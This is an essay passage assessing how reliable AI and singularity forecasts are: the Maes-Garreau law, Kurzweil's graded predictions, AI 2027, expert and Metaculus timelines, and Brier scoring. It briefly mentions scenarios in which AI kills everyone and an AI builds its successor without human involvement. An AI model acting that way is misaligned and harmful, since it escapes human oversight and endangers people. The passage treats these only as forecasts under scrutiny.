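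Hughes wants people to learn the typical errors so that they can separate a sound estimate of risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage". He does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. Someone who dismisses the whole discussion as "millennial hysteria" also fails to make this separation, and can miss a real danger because it sounds like an old story.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was sceptical of the prediction and expected human folly to be a more pressing problem than superintelligence. But he admitted that emotions and experiences coloured his perceptions as much as they did Kurzweil's. He thought the remedy was to give reasons that other people could refute.

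### The Maes–Garreau law

If the wish to escape death drives forecasts of the singularity, a person who expects to live another thirty years would tend to predict that it will arrive in a little under thirty years.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed this pattern among male colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into machines. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". The roboticist Rodney Brooks later said that she had collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find, and that in every case the predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It states that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them.

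The original evidence is thin. Maes did not write up her talk or keep her data. Kelly and a researcher gathered all the singularity predictions they could find, and about half the forecasters expected the event before they died. But Kelly assumed that everyone would live to 100, so a fifty-year-old's prediction counted if it fell anywhere in the next fifty years. Maes had reported a more specific and more suspicious pattern, in which the predicted dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life.

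Kelly also suggested that people place whatever they can imagine within their own lifetimes because they find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone. This explanation does not involve a fear of death. If it is right, the dates would still be unreliable, but they would not be evidence of wishful thinking.

### Testing the law on 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stricter version. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for them from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. In the 55 cases where he and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live, they compared the forecaster's expected year of death with the year predicted for human-level AI.

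The predicted year fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22 per cent. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen that close. In *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, Armstrong conceded that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but called this a very weak effect.

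AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked the result in a different way, by correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their lives, young forecasters should expect a much longer wait than old ones, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, almost zero.

These tests count against the Maes-Garreau law for human-level AI, but Maes looked at forecasts of uploading. AI Impacts notes that uploading could save a person from death, while human-level AI might not, so the wish to avoid death may affect forecasts of uploading more. Nobody has repeated Maes's comparison with data that others can check. AI Impacts also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity expect it sooner. That link is unlikely to be simple, because Yudkowsky and others who expect human-level AI soon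 also expect it to kill everyone.

Kurzweil's predictions show how easily a single case can mislead. He expects human-level AI in 2029, when he turns 81, which fits the law well. But he expects the singularity in 2045, when he turns 97, and few men live that long. A critic who quotes only the earlier date can make him look like a perfect example of the law.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the folklore that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A forecaster who chooses such a date can seem to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. The data gave the folklore some support. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better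 than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

That conclusion depended on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of the methods. As a result, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened.

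Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again and found that researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions. The share was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in this last group put it more than 75 years away. The groups do differ, but this doesn't show that the specialists know more, because people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. The test of the Maes–Garreau law did not use the faulty column, so the error doesn't affect it.

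### Early deadlines that passed

A predicted date can be unreliable even if fear of death did not motivate it. Turing expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool 30 per cent of judges in a five-minute conversation. Machines did so about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of conversations. Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. None was, but one miss does not prove that his estimate was unreasonable.

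In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take ten trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both happened early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached it by about 2017. Moravec had predicted the price of computing well, but the machines did not have the human-level intelligence he expected, because that also depended on other things.

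Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress through steady work and money. People can often predict grind, as Moravec did, but not when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, and wrote in 2012 that its age was a hint that it probably would not be solved soon. They added that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because mathematicians recognise how hard insight is to predict.

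They also explain that experience doesn't help much, because experts become good at tasks they repeat and whose results they soon see, and nobody predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets that kind of practice. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a later review, found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

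### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for other people to grade. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Armstrong organised the most systematic check, in which volunteers judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about half of them right. He thought this was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes how Armstrong then divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited new volunteers. They judged more than half of the statements false, a considerably worse result than for 2009.

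Kurzweil's self-assessment is therefore too generous. The grading is weaker evidence about his main prediction, because a forecaster could be wrong about many consumer products and right about the year AI reaches human level. But it suggests that his dates become less reliable the further ahead he predicts, and he chose 2029 and 2045 decades in advance.

Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, reviewed the records of many futurists and found that the worst relied on one big idea, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, whether or not the idea was correct. They also rarely studied their mistakes, and instead picked out a few successes to sell their next predictions. Prophets share this bad habit, but a person can have it without any religious motive.

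Kurzweil has kept to his dates of 2029 and 2045, unlike prophets who announce a new date each time the old one passes. Within a few years, it will be clear whether he was right about 2029.

Lists of failed predictions can exaggerate how often forecasters are too optimistic. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 23 predictions whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, and all but one expected progress too soon. But the list includes only failures, so it cannot show how often forecasters were right. It is also likely to contain more optimistic predictions than pessimistic ones, because a prediction that AI will do something by 2020 has failed if 2020 ends without it, while a prediction that AI will not do it for fifty years fails only if somebody does it sooner.

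### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a more recent and much more detailed forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 while working faster and more cheaply, and superintelligence follows within about a year. AI kills everyone in one of the two endings.

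The group later graded its forecast and found that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. A later grading raised this to about 75 per cent. The forecast was therefore too fast, but not by a large margin. The progress forecast for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months at 65 per cent of the pace and finish in March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would take about 31 months and finish in November 2027.

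The group graded itself, as Kurzweil did, but it reached an unfavourable result and published it before the main deadline. The larger weakness is that the early part of the story describes steadily improving AI agents, which many people expected, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Accuracy about the early part therefore gives only limited support to the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

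### Cautious forecasters

Sceptics have also been wrong, by expecting progress to take longer than it did. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat the top human players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found the same kind of error on a larger scale. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) on average gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, so the earlier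 miss may not have been just bad luck.

A forecaster could underestimate AI's scores on every benchmark and still be right about its effect on the world, for example that hospitals and factories will change slowly. But anyone who cites Good's and Kurzweil's failed predictions as a reason to expect slow progress should also count these underestimates.

Brooks grades his forecasts in public to try to hold himself accountable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions that run to 2050, when he will be 95 (Brooks 2018). He predicted that each event would happen "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime". He marks the accurate predictions in green, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard*.

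This is much better practice than choosing successes afterwards, but the format favours caution. If Brooks writes that something will happen no earlier than 2030, he is right whether it happens in 2030, in 2130 or never. A good score on such predictions shows that he was right to doubt the earliest dates, but it is little evidence of how long the wait will be.

### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would, by the end of 2028, build its own successor without human involvement at about 60 per cent. In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for full general AI, which also requires some physical skill.

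The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. This implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
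| Clark | AI builds its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything a person can | 2029 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms strong professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts surveyed by the institute | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The different definitions probably explain only part of the nearly twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the experts. The Metaculus users chose to answer questions about AI, so they may be unusually impressed by it. The experts belong to a group that has recently predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Clark co-founded a company that is trying to build such a system, so he has better information than most people and also a reason to sound confident.

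The Maes–Garreau law does not help in judging these forecasts. Almost every forecaster expects to be alive in two or six years, so forecasts with dates that near would fit the law whether the reasoning behind them was good or bad.

### Which claims could turn out false

Believers can explain away almost any failed prophecy if its terms are loose enough. Several claims about the singularity are definite enough to prevent this:

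| Claim | Date | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: AI matches the best programmers at lower cost | March 2027 | Companies still need top programmers for work that AI cannot do |
| Kurzweil: AI can do everything a person can | End of 2029 | One ordinary human task that no AI can do |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence exists | End of 2030 | No such intelligence exists |
| Allen and Greaves: no human-level AI in this period | 2045 | Human-level AI arrives earlier |

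In 2002 Kurzweil also made a bet, with $20,000 at stake in total, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The judges must question each candidate for hours, so the five-minute conversations of 2025 don't settle the bet.

Other claims are harder to refute. Clark predicts that people and AI will make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027, but scientists often wait decades for the prize, so nobody could declare him wrong in 2028. Whether Kurzweil's singularity arrives in 2045 depends on how one measures a billionfold increase in intelligence.

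A single result cannot refute a probability either, but people can score many probabilities against results. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no AI system has built its successor without human help by the end of 2028, Clark's 60 per cent scores 0.36, and a sceptic's 10 per cent scores 0.01. If one has, Clark scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81. Over dozens of questions, the scores would show which forecaster deserved more trust.

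The claim of reach has no deadline, so no amount of waiting could refute it. The claim of speed applies only once AI does AI research, so if no explosion occurs, believers can always reply that people were still doing too much of the work. To make the claim testable, believers would have to say in advance how much automation is enough and how soon the acceleration should follow. For example, they could agree to abandon the claim if AI did 95 per cent of the research at a leading company for three years and the doubling time of its models' capabilities did not shorten.
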